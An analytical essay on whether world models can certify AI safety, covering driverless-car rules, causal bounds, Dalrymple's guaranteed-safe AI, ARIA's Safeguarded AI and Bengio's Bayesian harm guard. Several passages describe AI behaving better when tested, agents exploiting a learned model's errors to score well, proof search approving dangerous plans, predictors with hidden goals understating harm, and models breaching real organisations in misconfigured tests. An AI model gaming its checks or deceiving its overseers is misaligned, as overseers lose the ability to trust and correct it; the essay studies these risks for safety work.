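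Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum approved the rules on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must run a safety management system and make a documented case that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. The rules consist of a UN Regulation on vehicle approval and a Global Technical Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal for the Global Technical Regulation as requiring virtual, track and real-world tests, followed by monitoring after the vehicles enter service. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* likewise lists simulation and track testing among the methods in the adopted framework. On these accounts, manufacturers can't rely on simulation alone under the UN rules.

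Physical tests independently check the simulator and can show, for instance, that it gets braking distances wrong. But a few dozen staged manoeuvres would miss an error that matters only in a rare combination of weather, traffic and human behaviour. To find such errors, regulators depend partly on reports from vehicles in service. As with medical devices, this is tolerable because each failure does limited harm.

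### Why records of past behaviour cannot certify a world model

Car companies have recorded a huge number of drives, but more data won't necessarily show that a world model is correct, because a model used to choose actions has to predict what would happen if the car did something different. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a model that has learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility. An engineer who wants to approve the car needs to know how its safety would change if visibility got worse, and the correlation alone doesn't show this.

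A digital twin is a simulation of a real process, such as a patient's illness or the operation of an aircraft, that people use to predict the effects of their actions. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) calls a twin "interventionally correct" if, for every starting condition and every sequence of actions, it gives the right probabilities for what would happen if somebody took those actions. It doesn't have to predict each individual case. The paper proves that if people in the data sometimes acted differently from the plan in question, even infinitely many records can't alone determine what the plan would have led to.

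Each record contains only the result of the action somebody took, not the results of the alternatives. People also choose actions for unrecorded reasons that may affect the outcome, which statisticians call unmeasured confounding. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2025) gives the example of a patient's existing condition, which can influence both the treatment a doctor chooses and how well the patient responds.

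A world model could underestimate a danger that human drivers avoid by using cues missing from its training recordings. In a hypothetical example, half of all cyclists have noticed the car behind them, and human drivers can tell which ones, perhaps from a glance or a nod. The drivers pass closely only when the cyclist has noticed them, and one such pass in 10,000 ends in a collision. If they passed the other cyclists just as closely, one pass in 100 would. A model trained on recordings that don't capture these cues learns that one close pass in 10,000 ends in a collision. A car that relied on the model and always passed closely would collide in about one pass in 200.

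More recordings of the same drivers would not reveal the mistake, because no driver ever passed an unaware cyclist closely. The recordings would look the same if close passes were equally safe for all cyclists. The model could match the recorded close passes perfectly on average and still be wrong by a factor of about 50 about the risk of the action it was supposed to judge.

Recorded data can nevertheless prove some models wrong. In 1990 the econometrician Charles Manski published limits on an unknown effect that hold whatever the hidden reasons for people's choices were. For the cyclists, they are

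P(close pass and collision) ≤ P(collision if every car passed closely) ≤ P(close pass and collision) + P(no close pass)

The lower limit assumes that a closer car would have hit none of the cyclists whom drivers passed at a distance, and the upper limit assumes that it would have hit all of them. Since half the encounters involve a close pass, the limits are 0.005 percent and 50.005 percent. A predicted collision rate of 60 percent must therefore be wrong, but the data can't distinguish the model's figure of 0.01 percent from the true figure of about 0.5 percent, because both lie within the limits.

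The distance between the limits equals the share of cases in which people did something else. Cornish and colleagues extended the method to sequences of actions and to groups of cases selected by what happened along the way. The limits can be much narrower for a group in which people nearly always acted the same way. They proved that no method can narrow these limits without further assumptions. They turned the method into a statistical test and applied it to the Pulse Physiology Engine, a simulator of the human body, using records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. If the simulator's average prediction falls clearly outside the limits, the simulator has failed in an identifiable situation.

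This test is useful for a digital twin of common medical treatments, because developers learn where the twin fails and can fix it or warn users. But Cornish and colleagues warn that passing many such tests doesn't show that a twin is correct. For an action that nobody has taken, the limits run from 0 to 100 percent, so no prediction about it could fail. A powerful AI system might well propose such actions, and its developers would rely most heavily on the world model to judge them, even though recorded data put the fewest limits on its predictions there.

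### What controlled experiments add

One way around the problem is to assume that the data contain everything that influenced people's choices. Cornish and colleagues think this is rarely true of typical data, but it may be close to true when a computer made the choices. If Waymo stores everything its driving software used to make a decision, no unrecorded glance from a cyclist can have influenced that decision. This gives Waymo's own recordings an advantage over recordings of human drivers, though it doesn't help with actions the software never takes in a given situation. The videos from which Genie 3 learned lack this advantage, because people in them acted for many reasons the camera didn't record.

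A controlled experiment doesn't need the assumption. If researchers toss a coin to choose the action, the choice can't depend on anything hidden, so any difference in outcomes is due to the action, apart from chance. With enough trials, they can check a model's predictions directly. Cornish and colleagues give randomised medical trials as the standard example. They add that confounding also disappears when the recorded state and the action fully determine what happens next, which may be a reasonable assumption for some simple engineering systems.

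The robot trials at Google DeepMind have much the same strength. Choromanski and colleagues decided which policies to run in which scenes, then compared the simulator's predictions with what the robots did. A hidden reason for choosing one action over another could hardly explain why the two agreed. Within the tasks and scene changes they tried, their results are better evidence about the effects of actions than a larger collection of recordings might be.

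Experiments still provide evidence only about the actions and conditions that researchers include, and the most important ones may be too dangerous to test. In the cycling example, 2,000 close passes chosen at random would cause about 10 collisions, while the model predicts 0.2. The experiment would reveal the error, but no ethics board would allow it. Engineers could use dummies on a test track instead, but they would have to program how a cyclist who hasn't noticed the car moves, and a mistake in that programming could make the close pass look safe again.

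## A world model as the only licence for an AI's actions

EU regulators will not approve a driverless car on simulation alone. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a larger role for models, which would help decide what an AI may do even if it is more intelligent than the people responsible for it. They doubt that testing could ever justify enough confidence in such an AI. Testers may miss a dangerous failure, the AI may recognise a test and behave better during it, and its own activity is likely to create situations that no test included. A mathematical proof could cover every situation that a model describes, including ones that nobody has tried. But the proof would be about the model, so people would still need reasons to believe that the world behaves as the model does.

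### How the three components work together

Given a state of the world and an action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next and what the AI would then observe. It can return several distributions because people may not know the right probabilities. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. It gives each policy (the rule by which an AI chooses its actions) a score between 0 and 1 in a given world model. The verifier calculates that score or puts limits on it. The AI may act if

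V(π, m) lies within the permitted range

where π is the policy, m is the world model and V is the verifier's result.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for a British research programme, gives an example of a specification. In words, it is

P(the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

To calculate this, the world model runs the same situation twice with the same chance events, once with the AI acting and once with the AI doing nothing. An injury counts only if it happens to someone in the first run and not in the second.

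A powerful but untrusted AI could search for the proof, and a much simpler program, the verifier, could check it. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of code are enough for such a verifier, compared with 100,000 for the software at Sizewell B. It could therefore earn the kind of confidence that Littlewood and Rushby wanted in a simple back-up channel. But even a perfect verifier can't detect a mistake in the world model. If the model leaves out a route by which a chemical reaches drinking water, the verifier may accept a valid proof that a factory never poisons anybody in the model, even though the real factory could.

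### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if people succeeded in building them. The last column of this table applies the reasoning behind V&V 40 to each level.

| Level | World model | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data and design | Tests of the AI itself in every kind of situation it will meet |
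| 1 | A learned simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | Comparisons with reality for every kind of action |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models scientists have proposed | The same comparisons, and a reason to think the scientists' models include an adequate one |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The audit, measurements of the parameters, and experiments on the causes and effects in the model |
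| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics | The proof, evidence that those laws apply, and measurements of the starting conditions |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | A proof about the AI, and evidence that the hardware runs the program as the proof assumes |

The robot simulator based on Veo and Waymo's generated streets would both be at Level 1. Engineers can compare the simulations with reality, but they can't look inside the models to see why a simulated pedestrian stops. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest reaching Level 2 or 3 by having language models write probabilistic programs, which describe causes, effects and probabilities in code that experts could read and inspect. The main difficulty would probably be making such models accurate enough, since a readable program can still be wrong.

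At Level 4, a sound simplification must allow for everything that the detailed physics allows, so all its errors are on the side of caution. If the exact laws imply that a falling panel lands within 3 metres, the model may set the limit at 10 metres but not at 2. These laws are very well tested under ordinary conditions. However, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect physics isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells, which people have to measure. The calculations would also be enormous.

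Level 5 looks the safest, but it can be used to answer the fewest questions. Nobody could prove that a useful AI never causes harm in any possible world, because in some of them a harmless-looking message sets off a disaster. People can only prove claims about the AI's own outputs, such as that a program never sends more than ten messages an hour. Dalrymple points out that specifications limited to inputs and outputs can't express any physical kind of safety. Even proofs about outputs assume that the computer runs the program correctly, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware.

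One system can mix levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest Level 5 for sensors and a weaker level for social phenomena. If the AI could do harm through people's reactions, the guarantee would be no more credible than the model of those reactions.

### How much would depend on the model

Besides the world model, the full proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues includes containing the AI, monitoring it while it runs and having a backup system ready. The monitor would look for signs that the world model is inaccurate and disable the AI if it found any. A self-driving car can't simply switch off at speed, so a backup controller would bring it to a safe state. Operators could also approve the AI for a short period, after which it would stop unless the verifier approved it again.

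These measures lower q, the chance that nothing else stops the harm, but they lower it less if they share the model's mistakes. Dalrymple describes a scheme in which the verifier checks, before every action, that a backup controller could still return the system to safety. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. As long as the checks are correct, a system that starts in a recoverable state stays in one. But the verifier uses a world model to judge what is recoverable. If that model overestimates a car's grip on ice, it will also overestimate the backup's ability to stop the car. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a separate model for the backup with weaker assumptions, such as that any road could be icy. This makes the backup more independent and more cautious.

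Monitoring helps only if it detects a model's error before the harm becomes irreversible. A monitor can catch a model that gets a reactor's temperature slightly wrong every minute, but it is no help if the first sign of the error is the catastrophe itself.

A world model with total influence and no barrier behind it is therefore a limiting case, which Dalrymple and colleagues do not recommend. It is still worth assessing because the safety of some actions would depend almost entirely on the model, even in a system with several safeguards. The effects of these actions would appear late, spread quickly or be impossible to undo, so the monitor and the backup would have little chance to help.

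### ARIA's plan for a gatekeeper

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, set out to build a system of this kind. Dalrymple directed the £59 million programme, called Safeguarded AI, and published its first plan in early 2024. He wanted a "gatekeeper" that would release an autonomous system only after a proof that

for every plausible starting condition, P(the system behaves unsafely) ≤ p

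AI models of roughly human ability would help experts write the world model. People would audit every change, and the audited world model would be the "root of trust" for the system's certification. This corresponds to Level 3.

The plan was to begin much more modestly, in a field that scientists already understood and could measure. Small differences in starting conditions should not make prediction hopeless, and the field should have an existing controller for comparison. Balancing an electricity grid was one candidate. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes SAGEflex, a project by one of nine teams working on applications. The project would use many AI agents to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries across Britain. Grid operators had not adopted this type of AI because it lacked safety guarantees.

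In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have spent £18 million on machine learning. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected general-purpose AI models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon anyway. ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of physical applications, although existing projects were to run to completion. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

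Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on tools for modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight projects that use AI to help prove software and hardware secure. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and ways to contain AI agents. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further call, with a cut-off of 31 October 2026, offering £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. According to the call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, teams must state their assumptions about attackers, and a separate red team will try to break what they build.

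ARIA's programme will now test the idea mainly where a model is easiest to get right, though none of its reasons for this is a finding that adequate world models are impossible. When an AI translates a program between languages, the world model needs little more than limits on the inputs and a description of what an attacker can do, whereas a model of the power grid has to include weather, ageing equipment and customers. Ammann also cites a good precedent in software, an American defence programme whose formally verified components withstood sustained expert attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

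Success with software would not show that a model of the climate or the economy deserves the same trust. By January 2026, according to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, Dalrymple himself was saying that the science needed to establish that advanced AI systems are reliable was unlikely to arrive in time. He thought the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides.

### The limiting case under V&V 40

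One of the more ambitious examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a "climate agent" that would design ways to stabilise the climate without harming ecosystems. Suppose it proposes spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere for 50 years, and whether it may do so depends on the world model alone. Suppose also that by the time anyone noticed a mistake, it would be too late to reverse the effects.

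A suitable question of interest is whether the AI's plan has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a famine that kills a million people. In the context of use, the world model's estimate from current measurements is the only evidence for the decision. The model has total influence over a decision where an error would be catastrophic, so it belongs in the highest-risk cell. One would then want the top gradation for every credibility factor.

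| Credibility factor | Can it reach the top gradation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code verification | Yes, if people can read the model | Engineers can prove that the program solves its equations correctly |
| Calculation verification | In principle | The verifier can bound the numerical error, though the calculation may be too large |
| Model inputs | Only in part | Scientists can state the uncertainty in what they measure but not in what they overlook |
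| Number of test samples | No | There is only one climate |
| Range of test conditions | No | Covering the range would mean carrying out harmful plans |
| Comparison of outputs | Yes, where measurements exist | Modellers can include the uncertainties on both sides |
| Applicability | No | The plan is new, and carrying it out changes the conditions |

Verification could be more rigorous here than in any of the medical or spaceflight cases. Morrison and colleagues could only estimate the numerical error in their blood-pump model, whereas a verifier might prove a limit on such error here. This advantage disappears at Level 1, as it did for Waymo's generated streets.

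Comparator data would be very scarce, though volcanoes provide some. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it put reflective particles into the upper atmosphere and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two. Like the cosmic rays in the argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the eruption was a natural experiment that would have been too risky to run deliberately. But it was a single pulse, so it provides little evidence about 50 years of spraying, and few eruptions of that size have occurred since scientists began to measure their effects well.

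The specification makes validation harder still, because it compares the plan with doing nothing, and only one of the two can happen. Even randomised experiments can't fully solve this. Suppose a person has a 1 percent chance of harm with or without the AI. The AI may be harmless, or it may save some people and injure an equal number of others. The probability in Dalrymple's specification could then be anything from 0 to 1 percent, and his limit is 0.01 percent. A causal model can supply an exact figure, but observing groups with and without the AI can't confirm it.

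Test conditions and applicability matter most. Nobody will cause a series of famines to find the threshold. As the spraying continued, the climate, crops and governments would also move further from the conditions in which the model had been checked. The best evidence of applicability would be observations of a very similar plan in a very similar world, but with those observations, the model would no longer have total influence over the decision. The same is true of the evidence needed for the top validation grade under NASA's standard.

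An electricity grid would be much easier to assess. Its operators have years of records and can try a new controller in one district first. They could get close to the top gradation for ordinary faults, and after most failures they could still restore the supply and correct the model.

### The chance of an error over many steps

V&V 40 can't turn any of these grades into a probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula that can, provided somebody knows how often the world model is wrong. Suppose the chance of an error is at most ε at each of n steps, and somebody has proved that the AI meets its specification in the model. If the model is right at all n steps, the proof applies to what really happens. The AI therefore meets the specification in reality with probability of at least

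(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million and the AI takes a million steps, this comes to

(1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

An AI that acted once a second would take a million steps in less than 12 days, and the guaranteed minimum chance of safety would by then have fallen to 37 percent. The true chance could be much higher because most errors would probably do no harm, which the formula doesn't account for.

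When the total risk is small, it is roughly n × ε. A limit of 1 in 10,000 over a million steps therefore requires ε to be about 1 in 10 billion.

| Steps | Guaranteed chance of safety if ε is 1 in a million | ε needed to keep the total risk below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.99% | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million | 37% | 1 in 10 billion |

By the 3/p rule, demonstrating the last figure through comparisons with reality would take 30 billion correct predictions in a row.

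The formula also assumes that the limit on ε holds at every step, whatever has happened before. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the climate model omits a chemical reaction, and that the omission makes all its predictions wrong. Before anyone has seen a result, the chance of an error at each step is then at least 1 percent. With ε at 1 percent, the formula guarantees only a 0.004 percent chance of safety after 1,000 steps. This is far too pessimistic, because the omission would affect every step or none, so the plan has a 99 percent chance of being safe if nothing else can go wrong. But the risk can't fall below 1 percent, however accurate the model would be without the omission. The weapons codes and the collider's safety argument had the same problem with shared errors.

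Three more assumptions about the rest of the system are that the specification describes every outcome people want to prevent, that the verifier is correct, and that the proof establishes safety in the model with certainty. Dalrymple's example specification permits a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm even if the model is perfect. That would use up the whole allowance in the table and leave none for the model's errors.

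If each approval covers only 100 steps, each guarantee is 99.99 percent, but 10,000 approvals in a row cover a million steps, and the combined guarantee is again 37 percent. Approving fewer steps at a time therefore reduces the overall risk only if people learn something between approvals, such as that the model's predictions have begun to drift, and can still stop the AI.

### Why tests on typical actions are not enough

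The limit on ε must also hold for the actions the AI takes. Developers would probably estimate the error rate from typical actions, such as the past decisions of human operators or a random sample of plans. But an AI that plans ahead considers many actions and picks the one that scores best in the model. An action may score best because it is good, or because the model is wrong about it.

Suppose the model wrongly approves 1 in 10,000 candidate plans and the AI searches through N independent candidates. The chance that it meets at least one wrongly approved plan is

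1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)ᴺ

This is 1 percent for 100 candidates, about 10 percent for 1,000, 63 percent for 10,000 and more than 99.99 percent for 100,000. The figures would be lower if many of the candidates were variants of the same plan.

The AI may find a bad plan that the model has approved without choosing it. If it picked at random from the approved plans, its chance of picking a bad one would stay close to 1 in 10,000 however long it searched. If the model's mistakes always made bad plans look best, the AI would choose a bad plan whenever it found one, and the chance of that after 10,000 candidates is 63 percent. Real cases should lie somewhere between, but there is some reason to expect bad plans to look attractive. Precautions usually require money or time, so a plan that skips one looks better, and a model that doesn't represent the danger will rate it as equally safe.

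Ordinary validation can give false reassurance. If the model judged 30,000 randomly chosen plans without a mistake, developers could claim an error rate below 1 in 10,000 for such plans, but they would still know very little about a plan selected by a long search.

Researchers have seen this happen in model-based reinforcement learning, where an AI learns by trial and error inside a model of its environment. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to predict a video game in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. They then trained an AI player entirely inside the predicted game, and it found a way of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from shooting. With the least random version of the model, the player survived for about 2,100 time steps in the predicted game but only about 190 in the real one, slightly fewer than a player that moved at random. The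 training rewarded survival in the model, and exploiting the model's mistake was an easy way to survive.

Adding randomness to the predictions made the trick unreliable. The best player then survived for about 900 steps in the model and about 1,100 in the real game. This supports Dalrymple and colleagues' view that a world model should include uncertainty. But Ha and Schmidhuber found how much randomness worked best by testing the players in the real game, where losing did no harm. In 2018, Thanard Kurutach and colleagues reduced the problem differently, by training an AI on several learned models at once, so that a trick that worked in one tended to fail in the others. This would not help with a mistake common to all the models. Both experiments are good evidence that a search can exploit a model's errors, but they used small models of simple tasks, so it is hard to infer from them how often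 a search would exploit a much better model.

The original plan for Safeguarded AI could have created the same pressure. An AI would propose a controller and, if the proof failed, try again until a proof succeeded. In the interview with ARIA, Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder to "reward hack" than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. He is right about the cases in the model, but if a dangerous plan is safe according to the model, an AI that is good at finding proofs can find a valid proof for that plan. Dalrymple and colleagues warn about a similar effect in safety specifications, where a measurable substitute for harm may stop matching real harm once an AI optimises for it.

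### Whether an adequate world model is possible

People are probably the hardest part of the world to model. The effects of the spraying plan would depend on how governments, farmers and armies reacted over decades. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anybody could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and interpretable, and they note that such a model would be a form of artificial general intelligence. They instead propose a nondeterministic world model, which specifies a set of things that people might do without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier then has to show that the AI is safe in every case.

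Nondeterminism avoids having to predict people, but it can leave the AI with few permitted actions. Suppose a pedestrian might step out 1 metre in front of a car at any moment, and the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. Even if it reacts instantly, it can't exceed √(2 × 7 × 1) ≈ 3.7 metres per second, or about 13 km/h, and still stop in time. To let the car drive at 50 km/h, engineers have to assume that pedestrians don't do this, and that assumption will occasionally be wrong. If the climate model allowed for every possible political reaction, including war, the verifier would probably reject every plan except doing nothing.

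Another objection is that a model can contain the right laws but start from the wrong facts. Dalrymple and colleagues would infer the starting conditions from data and treat the remaining uncertainty conservatively, and ARIA's original plan required a proof for every plausible starting condition. This works for uncertainty people know about. If chemists know only that a lake's pH is between 6 and 7, the verifier can check the whole range. But it won't check for a toxin nobody suspects, because none of the listed starting conditions includes one.

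An AI's own actions may also change the world until the model no longer fits. Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests because they think people should assume that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. That assumption also counts against any world model fitted to data from before the change. A causal model should cope better than a record of correlations, since the laws of chemistry will stay the same whatever the AI does. But people who trade with the AI, depend on it or attack it may change their habits. Monitoring could detect some of these changes if they became visible before the harm was done.

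Some critics argue that the world is too complex for anyone to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include estimates of its own uncertainty, so a poor model produces a weak guarantee rather than a false one. This is a good answer for errors that the modellers have thought of, but as the National Academies found with the weapons codes, an uncertainty estimate doesn't include physics that everyone has overlooked.

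Proponents also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for people to build an adequate model. That is a strong reply to the claim that good models are impossible in principle. But an AI carrying out an attack needs to predict only the effects of its own plan, while a safety model has to be right about every plan it approves. An AI could also cause a disaster by accident, without predicting anything well.

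Their broadest reply is that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They are right, and writing assumptions down is useful and might have helped the Columbia analysts. But some strategies require far fewer beliefs than others. To trust a switch that cuts an AI's power, people need to understand the switch, the power supply and what the AI could do before they cut the power, whereas trusting the model that approves the spraying plan requires them to be right about chemistry, oceans, crops and politics for 50 years.

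Even simple beliefs about an environment can be wrong. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed breaches of real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The testers had presumably believed that the models could reach only practice targets. That is a much smaller claim than any climate forecast, and they could probably have checked it directly.

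Dalrymple and colleagues could answer that a description of a switch, or of a test network, is a very small world model. If so, their proposal is most credible for tasks where the model can be small enough for people to check nearly all of it, such as the software projects that ARIA now funds.

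## Bounding harm over many possible world models

A proof about one world model gives no protection if that model is wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guard that uses many world models, which they call theories. Before an AI acts, the guard looks for a theory that fits the data reasonably well and under which the action has a high chance of causing harm. If it finds one, it rejects the action. This guard could serve as the verifier in the proposal for guaranteed-safe AI, which Bengio also helped write.

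Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. In a majority vote, the others can outvote the member who is right about a danger. If the committee instead acts only when its most worried member accepts the risk, the true risk can't be higher than that member's estimate. But a large enough committee will include somebody who objects to everything. The guard therefore has to ignore theories that the data make implausible, and most of the mathematics is about doing this without ignoring the true one.

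### How data change the weight of a theory

Each theory starts with a prior probability of being true. Bayes' theorem turns this into a posterior, the probability after the data:

posterior ∝ prior × probability of the data if the theory is true

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The guard scales the results so that they add up to 1.

The easiest data to analyse are independent and identically distributed, like repeated throws of one die. Suppose that all the theories predict different data and that the true theory has a prior above zero. The posterior of the true theory then approaches 1 as data accumulate. For each action, the guard picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. Let w be a theory's posterior and h the chance of harm it predicts. Once the true theory has the largest posterior,

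w(true) × h(picked) ≥ w(picked) × h(picked) ≥ w(true) × h(true)

The left-hand inequality holds because w(true) is the largest posterior, and the right-hand one because the guard picked the largest product. Dividing by w(true) shows that the true chance of harm is no higher than the guard's estimate.

The theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes. If a fault occurs in one operation in 1,000 and the rate is one in 10,000 under a rival theory, it takes about 4,900 operations on average before the data favour the truth by a factor of 1,000. If two theories differ only about an action that nobody has tried, no amount of data will distinguish them. The theorem excludes such pairs by requiring every theory to predict different data, but these pairs matter most for a catastrophe that has never happened.

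### When earlier actions affect the data

An AI that learns as it acts chooses its actions based on earlier results, so its data are not independent, and the true theory may never come to dominate. Bengio and colleagues use a weaker result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. If the prior is 1 percent and δ is 5 percent, the posterior has at least a 95 percent chance of never falling below 0.05 percent.

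They explain this by comparing the inverse of the true theory's posterior to a share price. When the true theory generates the data, this inverse doesn't rise on average, so nobody could expect to profit from such a share. If the share had more than a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting price, a buyer who waited until then to sell would make money on average.

The guard ranks the theories from most to least plausible and keeps a theory if

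its posterior ≥ α × the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it

The parameter α sets how implausible a theory must be before the guard ignores it. The guard keeps only the most probable theory when α is 1 and nearly all theories when α is close to 0. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guard keeps the true theory at every step. As long as it does, the true chance of harm is no higher than the highest chance predicted by any theory it keeps.

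This guarantee covers all steps at once, unlike the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ for a single world model. But each approved action can carry a risk up to the guard's threshold, and those risks add up, so a long run of actions needs a threshold as strict as the limit on ε.

### Three theories about one action

Suppose an AI that runs a chemical plant proposes a new coolant, and the guard's threshold is a 1 percent chance of a serious accident. The guard gives each of its three theories, A, B and C, a prior of one third. The plant's records are 45 times as probable under A as under C, and 4 times as probable under B as under C.

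| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of an accident | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the coolant behaves like the old one | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| B: it slowly corrodes the pipes | 8% | 0.1% | 0.008% |
| C: it reacts with a sealant | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |

The products add up to an average prediction of about 0.42 percent, so a guard that used the average would approve the coolant. With α at 0.01, the cautious guard keeps theory C, because 2 percent is more than 1 percent of the total. The worst prediction is then 20 percent, so the guard rejects the coolant. The rule for independent data would also pick C and reject the coolant.

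With α at 0.05, the guard drops theory C because its posterior is below 5 percent. The worst remaining prediction is then 0.1 percent, so the guard approves. But the higher α weakens the guarantee. If the true theory has a prior of one third, its guaranteed probability of surviving is about 97 percent when α is 0.01 but only 85 percent when α is 0.05.

The average is correct if the posteriors are right. In 1,000 decisions like this one, theory C would be true about 20 times, and approving every coolant would cause about four accidents. Refusing them all would prevent those accidents but also reject about 980 coolants that each had at most a 0.1 percent chance of causing an accident. A plant manager might reasonably accept four minor accidents in exchange for using those coolants, but nobody should accept four catastrophic ones.

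The cautious bound also requires less of the prior, because only the true theory needs to have enough weight. The average is reliable only if all the important theories have roughly the right weight. Conservative Bayesian inference for software similarly accepts a more cautious result in exchange for weaker assumptions about the prior.

### An experiment with an exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guards on a simulated ten-lever slot machine that explodes if it pays out too much. Each lever either has or lacks each of ten visible features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. A lever's payouts vary around an average equal to the number of paying features it has. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, so the guards have 1,024 theories, all with the same prior.

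The machine explodes when a payout exceeds a limit set at roughly the average payout expected from the best lever. The most profitable levers are therefore the most dangerous, as a company's most profitable choices might be when profit conflicts with safety. The simulated player favours levers it expects to pay well. A game lasts up to 25 pulls but ends early if the machine explodes or the guard rejects every lever. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each guard at several thresholds and compared deaths (explosions) with reward.

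| Guard | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true list | Almost none at strict thresholds, many at 10% | The benchmark |
| Uses the average prediction | None at strict thresholds, many at looser ones | Generally below the benchmark |
| Cautious, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every lever |
| Cautious, α near 1 | Many, because it rarely rejects a lever | Higher, until early deaths start to reduce it |

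Even the guard that knew the true list lost many games at a threshold of 10 percent, because a 10 percent chance of an explosion on each of 25 pulls gives a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion. With intermediate values of α, the cautious guard performed much like the average. The rule for independent data was about as strict as the cautious guard with a low α, although the rule's assumptions didn't hold here.

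The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95 percent guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. If α is above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. In a separate test without a guard or explosions, the bound held more often at large values of α than the theorem guaranteed, but this was because of the less dangerous levers. For levers with a 50 percent chance of exploding, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The robot simulator had a similar weakness.

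The experiment is useful evidence of how much caution reduces performance when the theorem's assumptions hold. It can't show whether they would hold elsewhere, because the researchers included the true list among the theories, and a computer can easily calculate exact posteriors for 1,024 theories.

### What LawZero has proved since

Bengio is now scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that wants to build such a guard. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out the plan for a "Scientist AI", which would predict events without goals of its own. It would estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action causes harm and block the action above a threshold. Under the plan, a second Scientist AI could guard the first when the stakes are high. But if both had the same prior and data, they would probably overlook the same dangers, so the second would add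 little protection.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address a different danger, which is that a predictor might acquire hidden goals and deliberately understate harm. They propose training it to approximate the Bayesian posterior and never rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. The training data would also distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor tries to explain what people write and doesn't imitate it. Their main theorem is

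P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false assurances. For instance, if harming 100 users required misjudging 100 messages to each of them, and each misjudgement had an independent 1 in 100 chance, R would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, since real errors are not independent. They acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. They also acknowledge that a search for dangerous predictors could refute the claim that R is small but couldn't confirm it by itself.

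This is a plausible argument against slow, coordinated deception, but it covers little of the highest-risk cell. It excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and one such mistake could get a disastrous plan to cool the climate approved. It also measures safety against the posterior rather than the real world, and leaves open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

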